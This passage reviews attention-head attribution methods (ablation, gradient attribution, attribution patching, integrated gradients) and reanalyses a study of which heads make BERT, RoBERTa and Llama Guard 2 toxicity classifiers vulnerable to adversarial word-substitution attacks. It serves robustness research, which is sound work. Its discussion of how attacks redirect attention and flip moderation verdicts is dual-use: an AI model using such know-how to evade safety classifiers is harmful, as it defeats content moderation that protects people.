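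There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads and Llama Guard 2 has 523,776, not counting larger groups. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) use sampling instead. They studied ten models that answer questions about pictures and asked each to name the main object in a photograph.

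Kim and colleagues began with single heads, replacing the image information that a head receives with an average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score in 80% of cases. They then blocked many heads at once, repeated this with different sets, and fitted a linear regression:

$$\hat{\pi} = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h.$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat{\pi}$ predicts the answer's score on a scale where blocking every head gives 0 and blocking none gives 1. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates the head's contribution. In the two-head example, the regression gives each head 0.5, while single ablation gives each head 0.

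The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in all ten models. To test the coefficients, Kim and colleagues blocked every head, then restored heads in order of $\theta_h$ until the score passed 0.8. This took fewer heads than ordering them by single ablation, by attention weight or at random. Bringing an intact model's score below 0.2 required blocking many more heads than had been restored to reach 0.8, and the gap was wider in larger models. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to produce the answer even though other sets are also enough.

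Because $\theta_h$ averages a head's effect over many partly disabled models, it can differ from the effect of removing that head from the intact model. In the two-head example, the regression gives each head 0.5, although removing either one alone changes nothing. Blocking many heads also takes the network further from its normal states than blocking one. However, the effects of blocking groups of heads are more relevant to an attacker who can disturb several heads with a single change to the input.

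### When ablation, patching and attention disagree

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a head's output. In activation patching, the researcher corrupts the input, restores one head's output from the clean run, and measures how much of the original prediction returns. Manipulability is defined by the reverse procedure, which puts a head's output from an attacked run into a clean one.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, applied both methods to TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The version they tested has 18 layers and predicts numbers rather than classes. They studied the attention between columns, which has three heads per layer, and numbered layers and heads from 0. In the first task, the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns of random numbers.

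For head 2, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, nearly five times the largest effect for either of the other head positions. Patching had its largest effect in layer 6. A researcher looking for the most important head would therefore choose L0H2 by ablation and L6H2 by patching, which are separate heads with separate weights, though they share a position number. One plausible reason for the difference is that corruption reaches the later layers by many routes, so repairing a single head in layer 0 leaves most of those routes corrupted, even if the clean prediction depends on that head.

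The layer where ablation had the largest effect also changed with the task. When the model predicted the square of the sum of 50 columns, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16 (0.074), although the effect in layer 0 was close (0.066).

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether focused attention identifies important heads. They measured focus by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all attention goes to one token and 1 means it is spread evenly. In the first task, L0H0 and L0H2 were equally focused, both scoring 0.22, but removing L0H2 had the largest effect in the experiment and removing L0H0 had almost none. This evidence is narrow because it comes from two artificial tasks and a model that isn't a classifier. However, Kim and colleagues likewise found that the heads with the most attention on the image weren't necessarily the ones that contributed most. Voita and colleagues found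 a fair match between focus and importance in translation, but one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in the sentence and had relatively diffuse attention.

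## How does gradient attribution rank heads, and when does it mislead?

Gradient attribution scores all the heads at once by measuring how the output responds to a very small change in each one, whereas ablation needs a separate pass over the data for every head. The gradient scores can mislead because removing or attacking a head is a large change, and the response to a small change doesn't always predict its effect.

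### From a head mask to a score

The head mask $\xi_h$ multiplies the output of head $h$. Ablation uses only two of its values, 1 and 0, but the loss varies smoothly between them and so has a slope at $\xi_h=1$. A first-order Taylor expansion extends that slope in a straight line down to 0:

$$L(x;\,\xi_h=0) \;\approx\; L(x) + (0-1)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}.$$

Subtracting $L(x)$ from both sides gives

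$$L(x;\,\xi_h=0) - L(x) \;\approx\; -\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in loss from ablating the head, so minus the derivative estimates that change. A positive estimate on clean inputs suggests that the head is crucial, and a negative estimate on attacked inputs suggests that it is complicit.

By the chain rule, the derivative is a dot product between the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, summed over the tokens $i$:

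$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i \text{head}_{h,i}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{head}_{h,i}}.$$

One forward pass produces every head's output, and one backward pass produces every gradient. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, scoring a model on 10,000 comments takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes, however many heads the model has. Full ablation takes about 48 times as much compute for BERT-base and 342 times as much for Llama Guard 2, though saving layer outputs roughly halves both figures.

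Michel and colleagues used the absolute value of the derivative as their importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

They also rescaled the scores within each layer. They found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative derivatives on different inputs would otherwise cancel. Taking absolute values suits pruning, where the aim is to find heads that have little effect in either direction. Pruning heads in order of these scores worked better than pruning them in order of their single-head ablation effects.

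### Why the sign matters

Taking the absolute value removes the sign of the estimated change in loss, so a head's score doesn't show whether removing it would raise or lower the loss. For the earlier three-head classifier, with margin A + B + C − 1.0, the table compares the signed estimate with the actual change in loss when each head is removed.

| Head | Clean, estimated | Clean, actual | Attacked, estimated | Attacked, actual |
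|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.19 | +0.79 | +2.25 | +2.40 |
| B | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| C | +0.01 | +0.01 | −3.60 | −2.15 |

On the attacked input, ranking heads by absolute attribution puts head C first and head A second. But C transmits the attack, while A is the strongest remaining support for the right answer. Removing C alone corrects the prediction, but removing both heads leaves the margin at −0.7, so the classifier is still wrong.

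Keeping the sign brings back the cancellation problem. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.4 on half of the inputs and lower it by 0.4 on the other half, the head's signed scores average to 0, and so do its ablation scores. In a toxicity classifier, this could easily happen to a head that pushes every comment towards "toxic", since it would help on insults and hurt on harmless complaints. Averaging the signed scores separately for toxic and harmless comments would reveal both effects.

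Gradient scores computed on clean inputs can't replace scores computed on attacked inputs either. The derivative at a clean input describes the network only near that input, so it doesn't show that C's output can fall from 0.2 to −4.0.

### The choice of output

The estimate for A on the clean input is less than a quarter of the true value because the classifier is confident there, which makes the slope of the loss small. The derivative of the margin would be exactly 3.0, the amount by which the margin falls without A, because the margin in this example is a plain sum.

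Some output measures give every head a gradient score of zero. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. It can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the intact model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that gradient scores don't work with this measure.

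The choice can matter a lot even when the gradients aren't zero. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which heads would improve a model's handling of ambiguous pronouns if they attended almost entirely to a chosen word. They then forced the attention weight on that word to 0.99 and measured the result. They compared the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when every head that helps ranks above all the others.

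Average precision for EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual text generator, was 0.005 with the ordinary loss on the correct word. It rose to 0.536 with a loss that compared the correct word with the wrong alternatives and counted only examples the model had got wrong. The gap may be smaller for a two-label classifier, where the ordinary loss already depends only on the margin between the two labels.

### Averaging the slope along a path

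The head-mask score uses the slope at one point. Integrated gradients, a more general attribution method, averages the slope along the whole path from a baseline to the real input. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied it to attention weights in BERT. For head $h$ in a layer whose attention weights are $A$, they compute

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha,$$

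where $F$ is the model's output, here the probability of the correct label, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. At $\alpha=0$ no token draws on any other in that layer, and at $\alpha=1$ attention is normal. In practice they replace the integral with an average over 20 steps. The result is a table with one score for every pair of tokens.

The method scales all the heads in the layer together along this path, so it can detect some redundancy. For the earlier pair of heads, either of which is enough for a score of 1, the score can be written as $\xi_1+\xi_2-\xi_1\xi_2$. With both heads intact, the slope for head 1 is $1-\xi_2=0$, so the head-mask score is zero, just as in single-head ablation. When both masks equal $\alpha$, the slope is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5 over the path, so each head gets half the credit. Two redundant heads in different layers would not get this credit, because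 the method scales one layer at a time.

Hao and colleagues rank heads by the largest entry in each head's table, averaged over inputs. A single helpful connection can give a head a high rank, and harmful connections don't count against it. The ranking can therefore find heads that support the correct label, but not complicit heads.

They compared three rankings by removing the lowest-ranked heads first:

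- integrated gradients over attention
- the absolute head-mask score, which they call the Taylor expansion method
- the drop in accuracy when each head is removed by itself

Each ranking was calculated from 200 held-out examples and tested on four tasks. The integrated-gradient ranking did much better than the accuracy ranking and was competitive with the Taylor ranking. On MNLI, when only 10% of the heads were left, accuracy was about 60% with the integrated-gradient ranking and about 40% with the Taylor ranking. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33%, so the Taylor-pruned model did little better than guessing.

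The weak result for accuracy differences may be due more to the measurement than to ablation. With 200 examples, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, and removing one BERT head usually changes very little, so many heads were probably tied. Ranking by the change in loss would have been a fairer test.

The rankings also depended on the task. The important heads were similar across three datasets that test whether two sentences agree or mean the same thing, but different for the film-review dataset SST-2. Hao and colleagues then built an attack from the highest-scoring word pairs, but they tested pruning only on clean inputs.

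Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, looked at why pruning by head-mask score eventually causes a sudden drop in accuracy. They derived an upper limit on the rise in loss, which for a two-label classifier is

$$\Delta L \;\le\; \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} I_h \;+\; \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lVert W^O\rVert^2 \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} \lVert \text{head}_h\rVert^2 .$$

The second term covers the curvature that the derivative misses, and it grows with the size of the outputs removed. The derivation treats the label scores as a linear function of the heads' outputs, so it leaves out the layers between them.

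The pruned BERT misclassified a film review in which some of the removed heads had attended strongly to the sentiment words. Choi and colleagues therefore combined the head-mask score with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is, which improved the pruned models by up to 15.2%. They tuned the balance between the two measures for each task and pruning level, which may explain part of the gain.

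### Gradient weights in image transformers

*GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads of ViT-Large, an image transformer, to improve attention rollout. Rollout combines the attention tables from all layers into a map of which parts of an image influenced the prediction, and it normally weights all heads equally. GMAR computes the gradients of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention weights. It scores each head by the sum of its absolute gradients, or by the square root of the sum of their squares, then divides that score by the total for all heads to get the head's weight.

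On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the weighted maps were somewhat better than plain rollout. When the model saw only the regions a map highlighted, its confidence fell by an average of 22.1% with the squared version, 22.6% with Grad-CAM (an older gradient method), and 25.8% with plain rollout.

These results concern the maps, and *GMAR* doesn't test the head weights by removing heads. The weights have no sign, so they can't distinguish helpful from harmful heads. The published pseudocode also computes one weight per head number and reuses it in every layer, although head 3 in one layer has no particular connection to head 3 in another.

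The head-mask score multiplies each gradient by the attention weight, so a connection that the head barely uses contributes almost nothing. GMAR's weights leave out that multiplication, so an unused connection counts if strengthening it would change the prediction. This is closer to what an attacker needs to know, but it doesn't show whether any permitted change to the image could strengthen the connection.

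### Estimating a transplant

Attribution patching estimates the effect of transplanting a head's output from an attacked run into a clean one, without carrying out the transplant:

$$\hat{I}_h = \big(h(x') - h(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h(x)$ is the head's output on the clean input and $h(x')$ its output on the other input. Setting $h(x')$ to zero turns this into minus the head-mask derivative, so the head-mask score is a special case. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every head.

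In the three-head example, transplanting C's attacked output raises the loss by 1.64, but attribution patching predicts a rise of only 0.26, again because the loss is flat at a confident prediction. Attribution patching gives the exact drop of 4.2 when applied to the margin. Even an exact estimate applies only to the attack that produced $x'$, which may not be the worst one permitted.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) tested attribution patching on Pythia text generators with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each head's queries, keys, values and output separately at every token. They use the method as a first filter, then check the highest-ranked components with real activation transplants. Ranking a component too high leads to one unnecessary check, but a component ranked too low may never be checked. They found two common reasons why components are ranked too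 low, designed a correction for each, and called the improved method AtP\*.

### When softmax is saturated

Saturated attention is the first cause. Suppose a head chooses between "imbeciles" and a harmless word, and its score before softmax is higher for "imbeciles" by a gap $g$. With two tokens, the attention weight on "imbeciles" and its derivative are

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dg} = a(1-a).$$

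When the attention score for "imbeciles" is 8 higher than the score for the harmless word, "imbeciles" gets a weight of 0.9997, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the gap is about 0.000335. If an attack reverses the gap to −8, the gradient estimate of the change in weight is 16 × 0.000335 = 0.005, but the actual change is 0.999. If the value at "imbeciles" carries 5 units of evidence for an insult and the value at the harmless word carries none, the head loses nearly all 5 units, while the gradient estimate of the loss is 0.03.

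Kramár and colleagues' correction recalculates the softmax with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat{I} = \big(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

In the example, $a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{clean}}$ is the true change of −0.999, so the estimate includes the whole loss of evidence. Using the true change for all the queries and keys together adds less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the gradient ranked too low.

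Another remedy is a variant of integrated gradients, described in *Beyond Patching* (2026), that averages gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs. Averaged from a gap of 8 to a gap of −8, the slope is 0.0625, about 186 times the slope at the start, and it gives the correct change in the weight. However, *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that in an older image classifier without attention heads, gradients from the flat part of the path often dominated the result, and they produced noisier maps than gradients from the steep part.

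The head-mask score avoids saturation in the head's own softmax because the mask multiplies the output after softmax. In the example, the score reflects all 5 units of evidence. A saturated head can therefore get an accurately high importance score, even while the gradient through its attention scores suggests that an attacker can hardly shift its attention. Saturation in later heads can still distort the head-mask score, since the gradient passes through them.

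A gradient can also vanish when attention isn't concentrated on a single token. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show this from the derivative of an output $z$ with respect to the score $s_j$ for token $j$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\sum_k a_k\,(g_j - g_k), \qquad g_k=\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_k}.$$

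Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight near 0 and a value of 0. Lowering the first token's score shifts its attention to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 and the derivative is nearly zero. Lowering both scores enough shifts the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0. An attacker would have to lower both scores together, but the gradient at the starting point barely reflects this effect.

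GIM, Edin and colleagues' remedy, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass so the gradient better reflects changes to several scores at once. It also adjusts the gradients for normalisation and multiplication.

### Effects that cancel within one input

The second cause of missed components in Kramár and colleagues' tests was cancellation between a head's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

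Counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues found in chat models would cause this cancellation. Kramár and colleagues address it by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that supplies the opposing effect removes the cancellation. The method needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and taking absolute values again discards the sign. It helped less with averages over many inputs, because the cancellations tended to differ between inputs.

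### How closely gradients match real interventions

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with real transplants in text generators of up to 9 billion parameters. On factual prompts, Kendall's rank correlation between the two orderings of heads ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, the two methods put about 68% of pairs of heads in the same order in Pythia-410M and about 86% in Gemma-2-2B.

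Agreement on the most important heads also varied. The next table gives the share of the top five heads that the two methods shared. In the first task the model names the person who receives an object, and in the second it completes a factual statement.

| Model | Recipient task | Factual task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 81.6% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.8% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 46.2% |

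The recipient task swaps one name for another, while the factual task puts a random word into the prompt. An attack that replaces words may be more like the factual task, although an attacker chooses the words deliberately. The lower figures are therefore a reason not to rely on gradients alone to pick a few heads in a classifier.

The size of the change also affects how accurate gradient estimates are. In GPT-2 on the recipient task, their median error was 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero. In Pythia-410M, the error was 13.3% with a replacement from another prompt and 9.4% with zero, so a gradient score isn't always worse at predicting zero ablation.

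One head shows how far a ranking can slip. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 (counting from 0) was 7th by real transplants but 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang reduce such errors by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta \;\approx\; \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This moved L4H11 up to 12th. The ratio of the second term to the first also serves as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

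The correction can overshoot when the change is large. On the recipient task in Pythia-410M, it increased the error for the five most important heads from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than from nonlinearity at the component itself. Kramár and colleagues instead emphasize saturated softmax, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and Wang changed head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax, and they tested local nonlinearity directly on neurons in the feed-forward layers. Kramár and colleagues found the problem mainly in queries and keys, which come before the softmax and matter more to an attacker who wants to redirect attention.

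A similar difference in aims explains the mixed results for GIM. Edin and colleagues report that it is the best method on a benchmark that removes many connections together, but Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tests of single heads. A method that gives credit to redundant parts will overestimate the effect of changing only one of them.

Gradient estimates can be almost uncorrelated with the results of real transplants. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two for whole layers in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. Kramár and colleagues had expected gradients to be less reliable for whole layers than for heads, so the π0.5 figure may understate the agreement for heads.

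Maka and colleagues changed the attention weights themselves, so their experiment comes closest to an attacker redirecting attention. For some individual examples, the gradient changed sign as they raised the forced weight from 0.01 to 0.99, so the initial gradient could point in the wrong direction. The average over many examples was more regular, but an attacker works on one input at a time and doesn't benefit from that averaging.

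*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few components accounted for most of the error in attribution patching and that each component's error was consistent across prompts for the same task. Because of this consistency, averaging over more prompts would not remove such errors, but a researcher can measure those few components exactly and use their errors to correct the other estimates.

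## Which heads has ablation found to be vulnerable in text classifiers?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga used ablation to identify L9H5 in BERT, L6H1 in RoBERTa and L1H29 in Llama Guard 2 as vulnerable heads (layers and heads are numbered from 0). They zeroed every head in turn on text that had already fooled the classifier. Zeroing L6H1 alone corrected about 70% of RoBERTa's errors on attacked Jigsaw comments.

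The reported figures imply that nearly all of the corrected comments were harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic, and that removing the heads corrected almost none of the toxic comments the classifier had missed. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the attack works through a single head.

### How the toxicity study ranked heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on two datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen, producing four classifiers. The Jigsaw comments come from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017, according to Perspective API, a comment-scoring service that released the data. ToxiGen contains statements generated by a language model about minority groups. Much of its hate speech is implicit, so a classifier can't rely on spotting words like "imbeciles".

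They attacked each classifier with the text version of PGD and kept the texts it then misclassified. This left 5,026 Jigsaw texts for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa, and 5,116 ToxiGen texts for BERT and 4,496 for RoBERTa. They zeroed each of the 144 heads on clean text to find the crucial heads, and again on the attacked texts to find the complicit ones. The clean test set used for this ranking was half toxic and half harmless, although only 7.9% of Jigsaw's test comments are toxic. Finally, they removed the top complicit heads cumulatively, adding one head to the removed set at a time.

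Two features of the attack affect what the rankings can show. A copy of BERT proposed the substitute words for both models, so the attack may understate RoBERTa's vulnerability, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga acknowledge. The attack also uses only a similarity score to limit changes in meaning. Waghela and colleagues, who designed the attack, report average similarities of 0.92 to 0.94 (out of 1) on reviews and news articles. A harmless comment could score that high even after the attack swapped in an offensive word, and "toxic" would then be the correct label.

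### The top complicit heads

Every attacked text had fooled its classifier, so accuracy on these texts starts at almost zero. The table shows how far it rises as heads are removed. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used a random half of the attacked texts to choose which heads to remove, and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Classifier | Top complicit head | One head removed | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
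| BERT, Jigsaw | L9H5 | 50.9% | 65.7% | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | L6H1 | 71.6% | 75.1% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | L9H5 | 23.1% | 24.0% | 24.5% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | L6H1 | 24.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 39.7% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe both Jigsaw classifiers as having a single bottleneck head. That fits RoBERTa, where the next four heads add only 5 points, but it fits BERT less well because the next four add 34. In the BERT classifier trained on ToxiGen, the second and third heads add 1.4 points between them, but the fourth and fifth add 8.9. Ranking heads one at a time evidently missed some interaction between heads in that classifier, possibly because of self-repair.

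The top heads' results on the held-out half of the attacked texts differ by less than 1 percentage point from their results on all the attacked texts, so very little of the effect is due to chance in selecting one head out of 144. But both halves came from the same attack on the same classifier, so the check doesn't test whether the effect holds for other kinds of attack or other classifiers.

On Jigsaw, L9H5 and L6H1 also top the clean rankings, so they contribute to accuracy on clean text as well as to vulnerability. Removing either lowers accuracy on balanced clean text by 5 to 12 points, which is a large drop for one head. When Michel and colleagues removed all but the best head from a layer of BERT, accuracy on sentence pairs never fell by as much as 1 point.

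Each model also has the same top complicit head on both datasets. BERT's two lists of five share L9H5 and L10H11, and RoBERTa's share L6H1 and L0H7. Two lists of five chosen at random from 144 heads would share two or more heads about 1% of the time.

Pretraining may have already given these heads a role useful for judging toxicity, which fine-tuning on either dataset then built on. Alternatively, some heads may have such large outputs that zeroing them disturbs any classifier built on that model. Mean ablation would help distinguish between these explanations because it preserves the constant part of a head's output.

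### The first version gave a different answer

In the first version of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's study, posted in September 2025, the crucial and complicit heads were different. In the revision, which appeared between November 2025 and late May 2026, they coincide on Jigsaw. The abstract listed with the revision in May 2026 still gives the older result.

The first version tested fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on a range of datasets covering minority groups. The revision is organised around four classifiers, one for each pairing of model and dataset, each with its own set of attacked texts, and it adds Llama Guard 2. New training data changes a classifier's weights and new attacked texts change its errors, and either could change which heads rank highest.

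The choice of attacked text seems a more likely cause than random variation in fine-tuning. The Jigsaw rankings depend heavily on whether that text is mostly harmless or mostly toxic. If random variation were large enough to change which heads rank highest, training on two very different datasets probably would not have produced the same top head.

### Which errors does removing the heads correct?

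The attacked texts include both harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic and toxic comments that evaded detection. To vary the mix, Furniturewala and Zubiaga built test sets that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% toxic and measured the effect of removing the top two complicit heads on each.

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the gain in accuracy on attacked text fell steadily as the toxic share rose:

| Toxic share | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
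|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, in percentage points | 87.1 | 67.6 | 48.6 | 29.6 | 9.9 |

These figures are enough to work out the gain for each kind of error. The gain on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the gains on its two parts. If $r$ is the toxic share, $N$ the gain on text that was originally non-toxic and $T$ the gain on text that was originally toxic, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-r)\,N + r\,T.$$

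Fitting this line to the five points gives $N \approx 97$ and $T \approx 0$, which means that removing the two heads corrects nearly every false alarm and almost none of the evasions. At a toxic share of 10%, the line predicts a gain of 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 87, and the measured gain is 87.1.

The next table gives the same calculation for all four classifiers, and its last two columns apply it to the change in accuracy on clean text. All of these per-class figures are fitted here from the results published by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who did not calculate them. The fitted lines for attacked text are within 0.4 percentage points of every published point.

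| Classifier | False alarms corrected | Evasions corrected | Change on clean harmless text | Change on clean toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 74% | 0% | +1.4 points | −20.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 97% | 0% | +2.5 points | −41.2 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 34% | 14% | +0.9 points | −2.3 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 26% | 40% | −2.7 points | +1.5 points |

On Jigsaw, removing the heads mostly shifts the classifier's answers towards "non-toxic". False alarms disappear because the classifier labels fewer comments toxic overall. With its two heads removed, RoBERTa also misses an extra 41 of every 100 unattacked toxic comments.

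The proportion of toxic comments in the attacked text also supports this reading, without any line-fitting. The Jigsaw test set contained only 583 toxic comments, so at least 1,832 of RoBERTa's 2,415 errors were non-toxic comments labelled toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would therefore get at least 75.9% of the attacked comments right, while removing L6H1 recovers 70.4 points. The gap is larger for BERT, with at least 88.4% for the constant answer and 50.5% for removing L9H5.

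The two calculations also agree. In a separate experiment, RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw text was 73.1% with its top two heads removed. The fitted rates predict 73.4% if all 583 toxic comments were among the 2,415 errors. That would mean RoBERTa misclassified almost every toxic comment as harmless, either because of the attack or because it had already missed the comment. The overall attack success rate of 32.6% does not reflect this because the great majority of the comments were harmless and much harder to flip.

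The shift also barely shows in ordinary clean accuracy. At Jigsaw's natural mix of 7.9% toxic comments, removing the two heads lowers RoBERTa's clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 94.5% to 93.9%, because small gains on the many harmless comments almost cancel large losses on the few toxic ones. On balanced text, accuracy falls by 19.5 points. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would score 92.1% at the natural mix, so clean accuracy there is a poor guide to whether a moderation system still works.

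Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the same test as confirmation that L9H5 and L6H1 are selective detectors of toxic text. That interpretation fits the numbers and implies that the heads are involved in false alarms, but it doesn't establish that the attack works by changing what they do. A head that pushed every comment towards "toxic" by the same amount would also produce this pattern, just as head D in the earlier example counted as complicit even though the attack hadn't affected it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare L6H1's output on the same comment before and after the attack.

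A simpler control would leave the heads intact and raise the probability threshold for labeling text "toxic". If that corrected as many false alarms for the same loss of detection, the particular heads would matter much less than they appear to from the headline figure.

The class mix also helps explain why one head can top both rankings. Removing a head that adds evidence of toxicity raises the loss on the clean set, where half of the comments are toxic, because the classifier then misses many of them. The head therefore ranks as crucial. Removing the same head lowers the loss on the attacked Jigsaw comments, which are mostly false alarms, so it also ranks as complicit. If the attacked set had contained only toxic comments that evaded detection, the head would probably have ranked near the bottom for complicity. Attackers in moderation usually aim to evade detection, so a ranking based mostly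 on false alarms measures the less important kind of vulnerability.

### What holds up on ToxiGen

The ToxiGen results are smaller, but a uniform shift towards one label can't explain them, because removing two heads corrects both false alarms and evasions in both classifiers. Lowering every text's toxicity score, for example, would correct false alarms but not evasions.

Removing the two heads also reduces performance on clean inputs only slightly, whatever the mix of classes. The drop is at most 2.4 points for RoBERTa and 1.9 points for BERT. On the natural test set, it is 0.7 points for RoBERTa and 1.0 for BERT.

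L6H1 seems to affect the two RoBERTa classifiers differently. On Jigsaw, removing it shifts predictions towards "non-toxic". On ToxiGen, Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that it biases predictions towards "non-toxic", since removing it and one other head shifts them slightly towards "toxic". This would explain why the ToxiGen classifier recovers more evasions than false alarms. If so, fine-tuning can reverse the direction of a head's effect while leaving the head at the top of the ranking.

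Removing these heads might restore some correct labels even if the heads don't transmit the attack. Waghela and colleagues describe an attack that can stop once the model misclassifies the text, so many attacked texts may lie only just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels. Almost any disturbance could then tip some of them back. Removing randomly chosen heads of similar size would show how much of the recovery is due to this effect.

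With five heads removed, the ToxiGen classifiers are still wrong on 60% to 67% of the attacked texts, so ranking heads individually finds no small group that accounts for the attack. The Jigsaw gains are much larger, but they come almost entirely from false alarms. On both datasets, the attacks targeted the intact classifier, so the results don't show how a classifier with heads removed would perform against a new attack.

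### Early heads in Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the experiment on Llama Guard 2, using only ToxiGen. The attack could change the user's text but not the fixed instructions around it, and it used gradients from the scores for the model's first generated word. It succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, or 80.5%.

Some of those successes were probably errors the model would have made anyway. In a separate test, Llama Guard 2 classified 69.2% of 500 clean ToxiGen texts correctly. At that rate, it would have classified about 1,384 of the 2,000 texts correctly before the attack, so roughly 225 or more of the 1,609 successes would already have been misclassified.

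Zeroing each of the 1,024 heads on 1,000 successfully attacked texts gave these top five complicit heads. Accuracy with every head intact was 3.3%.

| Head | Change in loss | Gain in accuracy when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | −2.759 | 37.3 points |
| L0H29 | −0.565 | 33.0 points |
| L1H28 | −0.387 | 20.4 points |
| L0H2 | −0.378 | 25.5 points |
| L12H22 | −0.376 | 28.8 points |

Removing L1H29 lowers loss far more than removing any other head, but it raises accuracy only slightly more than removing L0H29. Loss depends on how confident the model is in its wrong answers as well as how many it gives, so removing L1H29 must make many of the wrong answers much less confident without correcting them.

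The separate gains add up to 145 points, which is impossible for a joint gain. Removing L1H29 alone gives 40.6% accuracy, removing the first three heads gives 38.2%, and removing all five gives only 43.5%. Removing each head must therefore correct largely the same texts. The heads could act in sequence, so that removing any one of them stops the attack, or they could be unrelated heads whose removal restores the correct label on the same borderline texts.

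Removing L1H29 probably doesn't correct misclassified texts just by breaking the classifier, which would make it guess and so get a good share of them right. L1H29 isn't among the top ten heads in the clean ranking, which covered every head. Removing the tenth head raises the clean loss by 0.080, so removing L1H29 can't raise it by more than that. L1H29 is the study's best candidate for a head that helps attacks succeed but isn't crucial for classifying clean text.

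A shift towards one label is still possible, because Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't vary the class mix for Llama Guard 2. They also note that they haven't yet measured how much suppressing the complicit heads would reduce clean accuracy.

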